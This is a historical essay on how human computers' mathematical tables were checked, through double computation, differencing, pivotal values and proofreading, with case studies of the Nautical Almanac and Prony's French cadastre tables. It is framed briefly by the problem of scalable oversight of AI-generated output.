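# What happened to independent verification when human computation was automated

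## How people checked long calculations before machines

Until the 1940s, the word "computer" usually meant a person whose job was to carry out calculations by a set procedure. Teams of human computers were still common until the 1980s, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026). They worked for observatories, armies, financial firms and telephone companies, using slide rules, desk calculating machines and printed tables. Every office that employed them needed a way to find their mistakes, and the most trusted way was independent verification, which means checking a result by a route that does not share the person, method, data or machine that produced it.

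AI developers now face a version of the same problem, because AI systems produce code faster than people can read it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people cannot fully check unaided and the methods for doing so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two older definitions. One, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight. The other, from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), concerns systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. People may therefore lack either the time or the skill to check the output, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the shortage of time to come long before the shortage of skill.

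Verification capacity is the amount and kind of checking that the available people can do without the tool being checked. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, tie it to a particular error and ask whether people can still detect that error when the automated checker is unavailable. Computing offices were short of this capacity for about two centuries and had to ration their checking. Many of the errors they missed were eventually found because people kept using their tables.

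### What the tables were for

A mathematical table is a printed list of a function's values, which people looked up instead of calculating. The leading example was the table of logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply two numbers, a person looked up the logarithm of each, added the two logarithms, and found the number whose logarithm was the sum. This saved a lot of labour and, as the Whipple Museum's *Tables* points out, made accurate tables essential. A wrong digit in a table would carry over into the work of everyone who looked it up.

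Sailors depended on tables to find their longitude. A navigator had to compare local time with Greenwich time, and one way to find Greenwich time was to observe the moon's position against the stars and look up the time predicted for that position. A review in Times Higher Education, *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, describes how teams of human computers produced these predictions, which appeared in the *Nautical Almanac* from 1767, by filling in the blanks on sheets of instructions. Insurers also depended on tables. The astronomer Edmond Halley published an analysis of mortality tables in 1693, and The Actuary Magazine's *The History of Actuarial Science* credits him with a method for using a table of deaths to calculate what a person of a given age should pay for cover.

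Astronomers used more tables than anyone, and many of their tables were calculated from other tables. Dionysius Lardner wrote in *The calculating engine* (1834) that predicting the position of Jupiter required 116 tables, and Saturn another 116. A human computer could therefore do every sum correctly and still get a wrong result because of someone else's mistake in a table.

### Where the errors came in

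Lardner's article is the richest contemporary source on table errors, but it should be read with some care. Lardner was a popular lecturer arguing for the calculating engine of the mathematician Charles Babbage, who supplied much of the technical material. Lardner reports that forty volumes of tables, taken at random, contained more than 3,700 errors that their publishers had acknowledged. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, argues that Lardner played up the scandal for lay audiences and did not account for the decades of use and correction that had removed errors from the older tables. Swade's criticism seems right about Lardner's general alarm, but the individual cases in the article are more useful because they identify the table and the digit.

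Some errors lay in the method, meaning the formula or data behind the whole calculation. The *Nautical Almanac* used one set of lunar tables from 1766 to 1776, then replaced it with a better one. During those ten years, careful arithmetic could not make the moon's predicted position more accurate than the tables allowed.

Other errors were slips of arithmetic. A comparison with an unpublished French manuscript revealed nineteen errors in Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792. Lardner traced eighteen of them to the computer forgetting to carry a 1 or carrying a 1 when there was none to carry. The nineteenth was a 9 that a printer had set upside down.

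After the arithmetic, somebody had to copy the results out for the printer, and a compositor had to set them in metal type, digit by digit. Errors could arise even after the type was set correctly. In the logarithms that Adriaan Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628, a 4 and an 8 on neighbouring lines are swapped. Lardner explained that both pieces of type came loose during printing, stuck to the inking balls, and were put back in each other's places. If so, only some copies of the edition contain the error.

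It is unclear which source of error was the worst. Babbage was convinced that typesetting and printing did far more damage than computing (Campbell-Kelly, 1987, *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*). Taylor's nineteen errors suggest the opposite, but they are only the errors left in a finished book. Proofreading removes misprints more readily than bad sums, so these errors may be poor evidence of what went wrong most often during production.

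### Double computation

The most direct check was double computation, in which the same calculation was done twice, separately, and a comparer checked the two sets of results against each other and settled any differences. Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel worked as comparers in 1821 for the newly formed Astronomical Society, and Babbage was dismayed at how often the two human computers disagreed.

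The case for the method is a piece of simple arithmetic. Suppose each computer gets 1 entry in 100 wrong, and suppose the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Then both are wrong on the same entry with probability

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If two people separately compute a table of 10,000 entries and each makes about 100 mistakes, on average one entry will be wrong in both copies. Even then, the two wrong numbers will often differ, and whoever compares the copies will notice the error.

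Multiplying the two computers' error rates gives the rate of joint error only if their errors are independent. If both look up the same misprinted logarithm, they make the same error, and comparing their results does not reveal it. The rate of joint error can then be as high as 1 in 100. Even with no common source of error, joint errors are more frequent than the product of the two rates when some entries are harder than others. Double computation is therefore good at catching carrying slips and miscopied digits, which tend to affect one person at a time. It cannot catch a wrong formula given to both people, or any error introduced after the comparison.

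Computing a table twice also cost twice as much, and the work paid little. PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* quotes the British computer Peter Barlow, who complained that the time, the printing costs and the few buyers ruled out any adequate payment. Having two copies also did not guarantee that the work would survive. When Babbage prepared life-insurance tables in the 1820s, two independent calculators computed most of them, but both copies were lost together. Babbage had the tables recalculated, only some of them twice, and hoped they were correct.

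### Differencing

Differencing lets one person check a table without a second person recomputing it. The checker subtracts each entry from the next, then subtracts neighbouring differences in the same way, and repeats the process. For a smooth function at evenly spaced values, the differences soon settle into a regular pattern, and an isolated error disrupts it.

For example, the cubes of the numbers 0 to 8 have third differences that are all 6, so their fourth differences should all be 0.

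| | Correct table | 64 misprinted as 65 | 1 added to every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 | 0, 1, 8, 27, 65, 125, 216, 343, 512 | 1, 2, 9, 28, 65, 126, 217, 344, 513 |
| First differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169 | 1, 7, 19, 38, 60, 91, 127, 169 | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169 |
| Second differences | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 | 6, 12, 19, 22, 31, 36, 42 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 |
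| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, -4, 6, -4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The misprint introduces an error of 1, which produces a 6 among differences that should all be zero. The numbers 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 are binomial coefficients, and with alternating signs they indicate a single wrong entry. The largest is level with the bad entry, the cube of 4. Dividing that difference by 6 gives the size of the error, 1, so the checker can correct the table without recomputing anything.

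Every entry in the last column is wrong, yet the differences are perfectly regular. This is because the differences of a faulty table are the differences of the true table plus the differences of the errors. If the errors are smooth enough, their differences vanish by the same stage as the function's. Somebody who misread the instructions and tabulated x³ + x would also pass the test. Differencing tests whether the entries are consistent with one another, so it can miss a wrong formula.

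Most entries in real tables are rounded, and differencing magnifies the rounding errors along with the blunders. In *Checking by Differences*, the table maker J. C. P. Miller (1950) calculated that rounding alone can produce a fourth difference of up to 8 units in the last decimal place, so an isolated error is certain to stand out only if it exceeds about 2.2 units. Larger errors are easy to find. In Miller's example, the logarithm of 19 reads 1.27857 instead of 1.27875, with two digits swapped as they might be in copying. The fifth differences nearby jump to -180, 182 and -89. Adding their sizes and dividing by the sum of the matching binomial coefficients (10 + 10 + 5) gives about 18, which is the correction needed in units of the last decimal place.

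Taylor's logarithms contain an error that is harder to detect. A forgotten carry left six successive entries each 10 units too small. The correct entries rise by 45 at every step, and so do the wrong ones, so the error shows only at the ends of the run, where the step in is 35 and the step out is 55. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, argued that differencing would have exposed all of Taylor's errors, and that an experienced table maker could have found many of them by doing the subtractions mentally. Wilkes had worked with such people in the 1930s, and found it strange that Babbage and his contemporaries hardly used differences for checking. They assumed that the only way to find errors was to repeat the calculation or compare the table with another one.

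### Comparison with known values

Table makers often calculated a few widely spaced values, which Wilkes calls pivotal values, directly from the formula and with extra care. They then filled in the entries between them by repeated addition. This also checked the work, because each entry built on the one before. A slip carried forward, so the result the additions gave at the next pivotal value disagreed with the one calculated from the formula.

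In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage proposed a way to check the output of an engine that would calculate by differences. He suggested comparing the last number on a page with the same number calculated beforehand, and reasoned that if they agreed, the whole page must be correct. This check can miss errors, because two slips can cancel and, in some methods, an error shrinks to nothing as the calculation continues. In the *Opus Palatinum*, a collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, the first cotangent was wrong in its last nine figures, but the method used to build the table made the error shrink until it disappeared on page 86. Testing a value on page 87 would not have revealed it. The check also fails if the separate value comes from the same wrong formula as the rest.

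### Proofreading

The last check was to read the printer's proofs against the manuscript, figure by figure. Wrong digits were harder to spot than misspelt words because they didn't look wrong. Proofreading caught the compositor's errors, but not mistakes already in the manuscript or type that fell out later, during printing.

Babbage's logarithm tables, published in 1827, show how thorough checking could be. Babbage had the printer set the figures directly from an existing printed table, by Callet, which removed the copying stage. Readers then compared the proofs with six different tables over several rounds. The reading just before the printer cast the permanent plates still found 32 errors, and readings from the finished plates found 8 more.

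### Shared errors

Those six tables were less independent than they look. According to Campbell-Kelly, for nearly three hundred years all published logarithms derived from two works of the 1620s, one by Henry Briggs and the other by Vlacq. Computing logarithms afresh took so much labour that later table makers corrected and shortened the existing tables instead. Comparing Babbage's proofs with six related tables was therefore a good test of the printer's work but a much weaker test of the logarithms.

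A shared error is the same wrong answer reached by two supposedly independent workers, programs or models. Six errors in Vlacq's logarithm tables became famous examples. Surveyors preparing to map Ireland in the 1820s wanted accurate logarithms, and comparing the available tables led to a wider search. Thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822 had all six errors, as did tables from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and a set in Chinese characters that belonged to the Royal Society. One error, a transposed 4 and 8, even affected shorter tables that left those digits out. Sixteen of these had rounded from the wrong figure, so their last digit was wrong.

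People who did their own sums could also make the same errors without copying each other. In the letter to Davy, Babbage warned that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". The problem lasted well into the twentieth century. *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943) lists wrong values in Fisher and Yates's standard statistical tables of 1938 that reappear in a 1940 textbook by George Snedecor. Whatever the cause, a statistician who checked one book against the other would have found that these values agreed and had no reason to doubt them.

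In the most troubling case, two people working separately made the same mistake, with no copying or known misprint to explain it. They were computing a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society, and their figures for the position of the star χ Cephei agreed in every digit. William Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac*, examined the catalogue and saw nothing wrong. The astronomer Francis Baily noticed a discrepancy, recomputed the position to find the error, and got the same wrong number. He noticed the slip only when he went through the working again. Lardner reports that this had happened to other managers of computers, including the director of the French cadastre tables of the 1790s.

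If errors are independent and each person is wrong 1 time in 100, three people should all go wrong on the same entry once in a million. The three people who computed χ Cephei did so and also wrote the same wrong digits, which suggests that something in the calculation led them to the mistake. They worked separately, but presumably they all followed the same procedure. Lardner thought double computation more decisive when the two people used different methods, and Miller, more than a century later, also wanted a check to be independent in both method and figures.

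## The Nautical Almanac: two computers and a comparer, and what machines changed

The *Nautical Almanac* relied on double computation from its first volume. Its more than 250 years of publication show what happened to that check as the work moved from people at home to a central office, then to accounting machines and electronic computers.

### Maskelyne's system

The almanac saved sailors arithmetic. Finding longitude from the moon took more than four hours of calculation without its tables and about 30 minutes with them, according to the American museum Colonial Williamsburg. Somebody on land had done most of the work years earlier, and a sailor who doubted the result could check it only by doing the long calculation himself.

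Nevil Maskelyne set up the system after he became Astronomer Royal, the head of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, in 1765. He settled the layout within months and had the figures for 1767 ready to print by the end of 1766, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?*

Maskelyne gave two computers the first six months of a year and two others the last six. They worked at home, often far from Greenwich, and followed written instructions. The two people with the same months calculated every table separately, and a fifth person acted as comparer.

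Computers earned a fixed sum for each month of tables, however long the work took. John Edwards, a preacher and amateur astronomer who joined in 1773, got six pounds and five shillings a month. Piece rates reward speed, and the comparison was the main protection against careless work. Piece rates also gave computers a motive to share answers. Two who did so could both have been paid for one calculation, and the comparer would have found no disagreement, though the distance between them made sharing harder.

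During the Napoleonic Wars, pay rose to £225 for computing a full almanac and £250 for comparing one. Two computations and a comparison therefore cost £700, while a single unchecked computation would have cost £225. If the comparer spent all their time on checking, about two thirds of the computing budget paid for verification.

*Mary Edwards* (Croarken, 2003) counts 35 computers on the almanac between 1765 and 1811, of whom only Edwards was a woman. For eleven years the almanac paid her husband John for computing, though she did nearly all of it. This did no obvious harm, because the comparer checked the figures and not who had produced them. When John died in 1784, she asked to continue under her own name, and the Board of Longitude, which paid for the almanac, agreed.

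However, who did the work matters when the check depends on two people being independent. Mary Edwards went on to compute whole years of tables, half of the almanac's computing, with help from her daughters. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, she also helped to teach new computers. After the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, she compared six months of tables for each almanac while still computing six, presumably the other half of the year. These arrangements may not have caused any errors. But a teacher and a pupil can misread an instruction in the same way, and if they computed the same month, their results would have agreed and the comparer would have missed the mistake.

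The computers were also so efficient that they ran out of work. By 1793 the almanac was in print ten years ahead, and the Board suspended computing for more than four years. It paid Mary Edwards £34 for lost time, and Maskelyne found her other computing to do until work on the almanac resumed in 1797. A trained computer with no income might well have left for good, so Maskelyne's help probably preserved some of the almanac's capacity to verify its calculations.

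### Decline and reform

Maskelyne died in 1811, and the almanac passed to the next Astronomer Royal, John Pond. George Wilkins, who ran the British almanac office from 1970 to 1989, thought in his history of the office that Pond had failed to control the work properly (in Fiala and Dick, eds., 1999, *Proceedings, Nautical Almanac Office Sesquicentennial Symposium*). *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) says a little more cautiously that the work "seems to have suffered". An Act of 1818 put the almanac under the scientist Thomas Young, but the controversy continued for another decade.

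The checking procedure seems to have stayed the same during this decline, which no machine caused. Wilkins writes that when Stratford took over the almanac in 1831, two people working at home calculated each table independently and a third compared the results, as under Maskelyne. Double computation was therefore not enough to keep the almanac reliable.

But the almanac had lost several of the people who made the arrangement work. Hitchins and Maskelyne died within two years of each other. Mary Edwards had her share cut to eight months of tables after Maskelyne's death, never returned to comparing, and died in 1815. The system had probably needed more judgement and supervision than the written instructions specified. When two computers disagree, the comparer has to find out which is right, or whether both are wrong. A comparer who does this badly will send the wrong figure to the printer,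 and double computation has no further step to catch it.

The almanac's critics were not neutral. By Wilkins's account, Young made the almanac reliable for navigation again but did nothing to make it more useful to astronomers. The Astronomical Society wanted more than accuracy, and drew up a list of changes. *The calculating eye* (Ashworth, 2009), a study of Baily, Herschel and Babbage, connects the astronomy of the period with the rise of "an accountant's view of the world". People with that outlook would have been quick to treat wrong figures as a sign of bad management. In 1831 the Society's secretary, Stratford, became superintendent of the almanac. The critics had gained control of the almanac, which is a reason to be careful about how bad they said it was, although it doesn't show that they were wrong.

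Stratford set up the Nautical Almanac Office in London in 1832 to replace the computers who worked from home. Disagreements between two of them had often taken a long time to resolve. Staff in one office could presumably settle the same disagreement in minutes, but they could also talk to each other before their results were compared. The change also pushed out some experienced people, including Mary Edwards's daughter Eliza, who had continued her mother's work, because the new office belonged to the civil service, which did not employ women.

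It is unclear when the British office stopped computing every table twice. Two later superintendents, Downing and Cowell, apparently destroyed the archives before they retired. In *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office*, Sadler (2008) recalls that a later storeroom clear-out disposed of old computations and many other records. In the United States, which founded its own almanac office in 1849, the first human computers "carefully checked each other's work", according to the U.S. Naval Observatory.

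### Comrie's machines

Philip Cowell, who ran the British office from 1910 to 1930, never used a calculating machine. Wilkins reports that Cowell could multiply three-figure numbers in his head faster than his assistants could check him with tables. His deputy and successor, Leslie John Comrie, was a New Zealander who had joined the office in 1925. Comrie replaced logarithms with commercial calculating machines, then began using punched-card equipment made for business accounts.

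The largest job was the moon. Ernest Brown's tables split its motion into many repeating terms, each with its own table. To find the moon's position, a human computer had to look up a number in each table and add them all together, then do the same for the next half-day. Comrie turned every table into a pack of punched cards. Sadler describes the procedure:

1. The operator took the next card from each pack, which made a group of cards for one half-day.
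2. Where Brown's scheme called for a jump to another column of a table, the operator cut that pack at the right place.
3. A tabulating machine added up the numbers in each group and printed the totals.
4. A sorting machine separated the cards into their packs again, ready for reuse.

According to Comrie's own figures, which Columbia University reproduces, the work in 1929 needed 20 million holes in half a million cards and cost less than £1,500, compared with an estimated £6,000 by hand.

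Punched cards changed the kind of error that could occur. A person's mistake in addition spoils the position for one date, but a card with a wrong number on it adds that number every time it passes through the machine. Comrie reused cards as much as possible because he thought it wasteful to punch one for a single use. Running the job again with the same cards would repeat the error. Differencing could still find it, provided the bad card affected isolated dates.

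A common way to check punching was to have a second operator key the same numbers on a verifying punch, which amounts to double computation applied to typing. Comrie disliked this method and instead had a machine print the cards' contents for his staff to proofread.

The office used differencing before it had the machines. When Sadler joined in 1930, it was already checking the moon's positions this way by hand. His first job was to fill in the hourly positions between those calculated for midnight and noon. The midnight and noon positions served as pivotal values for checking his additions.

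The cost fell in 1933, when Comrie, after years of looking, found a commercial machine that could do the work of Babbage's difference engine. It was an accounting machine made by the National company, with several registers, each storing a running total. The operator could add a number to any register or transfer a total from one to another. This let the machine calculate differences up to the fifth as the operator keyed in a table. It could also build a table from its sixth differences. Comrie could not at first get official approval to buy one, so he persuaded the British Association for the Advancement of Science to buy it and keep it in his office. The Admiralty later paid for a second machine, which worked in degrees, minutes and seconds and existed only because businesses needed machines that could add pence.

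Sadler writes that these machines "transformed the methods of checking and calculation". An operator could now check a table from any source at the speed of typing, without a second computer or a comparer. Comrie found several thousand errors in a set of tables by a Japanese author, Hayashi. A German table maker, Brandenburg, offered a reward for each error found in his seven-figure tables, and Comrie collected it for many errors.

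The new check, differencing, was weaker than double computation in one important way, because it misses smooth errors. If the office built a table on the National machine from wrong starting values, the differences would still be regular. Small errors could also escape. The office accepted errors of 1 or possibly 2 units in the last figure for the sun, moon and planets, and relied on differencing to keep them within that limit. Errors of that size are just below Miller's threshold, at which an isolated error is certain to stand out.

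People still did the proofreading. Sadler recalled Comrie's attempt to find all the errors in another author's table of factors. By his rough figures, a first reading found 300 errors, a second, independent reading found 20 more, and a third found another 5. If every reading had caught the same share of the remaining errors, the first two results would put that share at about 14 in 15, leaving only one or two errors for the third reader to find. Some errors were evidently much harder to see than others, so separate readers tended to miss the same ones.

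### Who could still check the results

The office still used independent calculation for new or difficult work. For a book of planetary positions, Comrie wanted a worked example of a comet's orbit. Sadler calculated it in Greenwich and Julie Vinter Hansen in Copenhagen. Each used two methods, and they compared results often. The calculations were therefore done by different people and partly by different methods, which made the check more independent than Maskelyne's system had been. Observers later found the comet close to the predicted position.

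Independent checking worked less well for the moon. Different people had calculated different parts of the lunar tables at different times, and Sadler thought the final additions were especially likely to contain mistakes. Comrie agreed to a series of completely independent checks and asked Andrew Crommelin, a retired Royal Observatory astronomer, to calculate the moon's position from Brown's tables for one day in every hundred. The office had two positions for each day, so Crommelin was checking about 1 in 200.

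Although small, the sample complemented the differencing. Differences would expose an isolated error between the sampled dates, and a smooth error would go unnoticed only if it shrank almost to nothing on each of those dates. A reasonably experienced computer needed about six hours to calculate a single position. The weak point was Crommelin, who did the check. He did not know Brown's tables well, and his arithmetic had declined. Very few of his results agreed with the office's, and those that did turned out to agree by accident. Sadler spent many sessions at Crommelin's house going through the working, and found misread instructions, wrong table entries and arithmetical errors.

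Sadler eventually concluded that the office's figures did follow Brown's tables, apart from a few minor queries. He may well have been right, since he traced the discrepancies to particular mistakes. But he worked for the office whose figures were in doubt, and he settled the differences himself. Perhaps more worrying, the distinguished astronomer the office had asked for an outside check could not do the calculation reliably, and most of the people with enough practice to check it had produced it themselves.

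Knowledge in the office was uneven. The brothers A. J. and S. G. Daniels were quick, accurate and careful, but Sadler found that they knew the rules without much of the theory behind them, and he had to work out the theory himself from what they did. Junior staff often filled in one line of a calculation for the whole year, handed it back and asked what to do next. They could check that line but had little chance of noticing if the whole procedure was wrong. Sadler later thought that most of them could have learned to do more.

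Outsiders continued to compute for the office after it adopted machines. To calculate the planets' positions for 1940 to 1960, the office needed between a quarter and half a million values of trigonometric functions. Outside workers, paid by the piece, looked up most of them in tables and worked out the in-between values in their heads. The machines then did the multiplications. Other outside workers predicted when the moon would pass in front of particular stars. All of them supplied pieces of a calculation that the office planned and checked, whereas a century earlier people computing at home had produced whole months of the almanac, each with a counterpart computing the same months.

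Observing the sky provided a check that did not depend on anybody's arithmetic. When the moon passes in front of a star, an observer can time the star's disappearance and compare it with the prediction. This tests both Brown's theory and the office's use of it. Brown made such comparisons in the early 1930s, but the office did not. Predictions for the moon and planets continued to show errors that better arithmetic could not remove. Harold Spencer Jones, then Astronomer Royal, finally produced convincing evidence that slight irregularities in the earth's rotation caused them. Astronomers had been using the earth's rotation as their clock, so everyone who computed the tables shared the error.

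### Two offices and one almanac

In 1936 the Admiralty dismissed Comrie for using the office and its staff for private work, and Sadler took over. By then the office no longer calculated everything it printed. The main almanac offices had agreed in Paris in 1911 to share calculations, and by 1935 the British office was receiving its data on eclipses, the moons of Jupiter and most star positions from abroad. Sharing saved a great deal of labour, but fewer countries were calculating the same quantity, so there were fewer separate results to compare.

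Sadler and his American counterpart, Gerald Clemence, greatly expanded sharing after the Second World War, beginning with the *Air Almanac* for 1953. The Americans prepared the daily pages, the British prepared the explanations and supporting tables, and both offices read the proofs. From the 1960 volume on, the two countries' main astronomical almanacs had identical contents, and each office produced about half, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *History of The Astronomical Almanac*. Germany stopped publishing its own almanac and used the joint one.

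The British and American offices still worked differently at that time. Wilkins edited a joint handbook, published in 1961, explaining how they calculated the almanac. He sometimes had to add a second explanation or method because the British and American authors disagreed on the approach. Such differences are useful for checking, although they make editing harder.

Much of that variety has since gone. The joint *Astronomical Almanac* has taken its planetary and lunar positions from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California since the 1984 edition. *Numerical Standards in The Astronomical Almanac*, by Hohenkerk, Bell and colleagues, lists the sources behind the 2009 edition. Both offices used the same laboratory ephemeris (a table or file of predicted positions) and the same standard software libraries. This made sense because an almanac that serves as a world standard has to be consistent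 from one page to the next. The offices also made numerical comparisons when choosing between rival sources. But an undetected error in the chosen ephemeris would affect both offices' pages, and if both ran the same library routine, comparing their results would not reveal a mistake in it.

The offices now publish one almanac jointly rather than producing two complete versions for comparison. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Astronomical and Navigational Almanacs*, they redefined the division of labour in 1981, and the British office keeps the copyright in the material it contributes. It is unclear whether either office routinely recomputes the other's pages, but they have tested each other's work on occasion. Bernard Yallop of the British office recalls in *The Nautical Almanac and the changing role of HM Nautical Almanac Office* that when the American office supplied a set of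 short tables for the 1989 *Nautical Almanac*, he ran a computer simulation and found them as precise as their designers had claimed.

Britain now has fewer people available for this kind of work. Wilkins had to write almost all the basic software for the office's first electronic computer, which arrived in 1959. Sadler, who had been able to reconstruct the office's methods by hand, never learned to program. By the mid-1970s Wilkins was mostly an administrator and could no longer follow the technical details of the computing. When the office moved to Cambridge in 1990 it had four or five staff, and only three of them went with it when it moved again in 1998.

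Readers still look for mistakes, as they did in the days of printed logarithms. In 1994 a navigator named Pepperday published an article calling the almanac's instructions for calculators faulty. Yallop rejected most of the criticism but had doubts about one formula, which gives the compass direction of a star or planet. The 1989 edition had used an inverse tangent. The next edition changed to an inverse cosine because most American navigation schools taught it that way. The inverse cosine needs more digits for the same precision when the direction is close to due north or south, and Yallop recommended the 1989 version.

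## The French cadastre tables: two manuscripts with the same errors

In the 1790s the French government used double computation on a much larger scale than the *Nautical Almanac* ever had. The engineer Gaspard de Prony directed a staff that produced two manuscript copies of a set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables, each copy filling 17 large volumes. Both copies survive in Paris, one at the Observatory and one at the Institut, so historians can see which errors remained after the staff had compared the two.

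The *Tables du cadastre* came out of the French Revolution's reform of weights and measures. The reformers divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so the existing trigonometric tables didn't match the new degrees. Prony ran the Bureau du cadastre, whose main job was to survey France for a new property tax. Late in 1793 Lazare Carnot, who was helping to direct the war effort, asked him for decimal tables more accurate than any in existence. The tables cover the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000, along with sines and the logarithms of sines and tangents. Most of the logarithms have 14 decimals, and Prony meant the first 12 to be reliable.

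In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, Roegel (2011) sampled both manuscripts and recomputed the tables with modern software. He calls the study preliminary, and many of his findings about errors come from samples.

### A factory for logarithms

Prony said that he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins. Five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Planners who knew calculus used the formulas to work out starting values, wrote them on blank sheets and handed the sheets to human computers. The computers filled in the rest by adding and subtracting, then returned the sheets to the planners for checking. Babbage later cited this arrangement when arguing for a machine to do the additions.

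The main table of logarithms starts at 10,000. A planner supplied the top line, which has the logarithm, 4, followed by six orders of differences. The lines below it could be worked out by a computer who knew how to add and subtract but not what a logarithm was. The first difference in the top line is 0.0000434272768627, and adding it to 4 gives log 10,001. For the next line the computer subtracted the second difference, 0.0000000043420764, from the first, which left 0.0000434229347863. Adding that gives log 10,002, which is 4.00008685021165. The second difference also shrinks a little from line to line, so the computer had to adjust it by the third difference, the third by the fourth, and so on.

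Each run covered 200 logarithms on four pages. Runs started from the tables' pivotal values, so Prony could check the last line of each run against the next pivotal value, in addition to having every run computed twice. At 10,200, the sum is 7 units too low in the 14th decimal, an error that rounding over 200 lines can produce.

Prony wrote in 1801 that he had had sixty or eighty computers, and in 1832 that he had had between 150 and 200. Roegel went through the salary lists and thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. Every name he found in the tables also appears on those lists, which makes a large unrecorded workforce unlikely. He also calculates that 16 people, each producing 100 correct results a day, would need 500 days to compute about 400,000 results twice. One computer, Louis Saget, claimed 200 logarithms a day when he asked for a raise.

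The whole office was bigger than that. Peaucelle (2012), in *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, counts 76 people on its payroll in July 1795, including geographers and draughtsmen. He believes 45 of the staff eventually worked on recomputing and checking the tables, which is well above Roegel's estimate but below Prony's lowest.

The planners and the computers each worked in two separate sections so that two people could reach each result independently. The mathematicians probably weren't divided this way. Roegel thinks they sometimes supplied two different formulas for the same values, but where they supplied only one, an error in it would have reached both sections.

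The sections also don't correspond to the two copies. A few computers signed their pages, and Guyétant, Gineste, Vibert, Ferat and the younger Saget signed pages in both manuscripts. For the numbers from 56,800 to 57,000, Vibert signed the Institut copy and Guyétant signed what is presumably the Observatory copy, so different people signed the two computations, as they should in double computation. There are too few signatures to show whether the office always did this.

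### How the copies came to agree

Roegel infers from the manuscripts that when two results differed, somebody redid one of the calculations so that the copies would match. Checking stopped once the figures agreed, so a mistake both people had made stayed in.

Roegel found that the two copies were nearly identical, including their errors, except in the logarithms of 1 to 10,000. Many of the shared errors could arise without copying. The computers had to round at every step, and two people who correctly follow the same rounding rule will get the same slightly wrong digits. For 95,000, for example, the additions in both copies give a logarithm ending in 8899, while the true one ends in 8885. Roegel programmed the rounding rule and also got 8899.

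Both manuscripts have strips of paper pasted over the same lines, such as 11,391 to 11,400 and 12,586 to 12,600, and rounding can't explain the match. When a run of additions had drifted too far from the next starting value, somebody would often cover its last few lines with a strip and work backwards from the next run. Roegel could find no firm rule for when the staff did this, and the number of lines varies, so two sections that never conferred would hardly have made the same choices so often. Somebody must have adjusted one copy to fit the other, or told both sections what to do.

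A copying mistake in the sine table survived all this. At the top of one page, somebody wrote a 4 instead of a 9 in the fourth difference, and the error in the following sines grows to two units in the 22nd decimal. Both manuscripts have the same mistake. According to Roegel, somebody miscopied the line onto a new page for one section, then copied it from there for the other, so both sections started from the same wrong number. The mistake could have been caught where the additions meet a run worked backwards from a later starting value, because the two sines differ there by more than Prony's tolerance, but nobody seems to have noticed.

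A worse case is in an auxiliary table for small angles. In the Institut copy, a computer added 3,525 to 858,338 and wrote 862,863, which is 1,000 too much. The error continued down the column for many pages. Somebody found it and corrected the figures by hand to the foot of a page, but left the next twelve pages uncorrected. In the Observatory copy, the figures were written correctly down to the same line, but the next page opens with the wrong number from the Institut copy, and the error continues through the same twelve pages.

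Two independent calculations could not produce that pattern, so at least this part of the Observatory copy must have come from the faulty sheets. Roegel thinks the computers probably smuggled the bad pages past the planners, who either checked them poorly or let them through on purpose.

Edward Sang, a table maker who distrusted the French work, had suspected copying in 1875. Under Prony's system, computers found out only at the end of a long run whether their work was right, and Sang concluded that they had exchanged sheets and corrected them against each other. He complained of "a laxity of discipline", though he had never seen the manuscripts. Roegel considers the charge exaggerated, because the computers would have been risking their jobs and the planners would probably have noticed. He accepts that Sang may be right in isolated cases, and the twelve pages look like one.

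The copies' independence also depends on when the staff made them. In Roegel's account, the two computations ran side by side and finished around the middle of 1796. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, argues from the office's archives that the staff had computed the tables only once by March 1795. They then computed a shorter table. Prony later said that they had done so twice in nine days, without error, but the surviving manuscript has many pen corrections, often in the third or fourth decimal. In Peaucelle's account, these errors made Prony doubt the large tables as well, so he ordered a second computation, which began in November 1795. The corrections lasted until February 1798. The checking, which Peaucelle calls an inefficient form of control, occupied twice as many people as the first computation and took about two and a half years, compared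 with nine months.

Two documents count against this chronology. The astronomer Lalande wrote in 1795 that Prony's computers were doing everything twice, and a proofreading plan from January 1795 also assumes that there were two manuscripts. Peaucelle may therefore have dated the start of the second computation too late. If he is right, though, the people making the second manuscript had a finished set of answers in the same office.

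The proofreading plan was also a kind of double computation. Eight correctors would work in two groups of four, with two people in each group holding the manuscripts and two holding the printed proofs. The second group would repeat the first group's comparison the next day. If the four marked-up proofs did not agree, the office would lock them away and start again with fresh ones. It is unclear how much of this the staff did.

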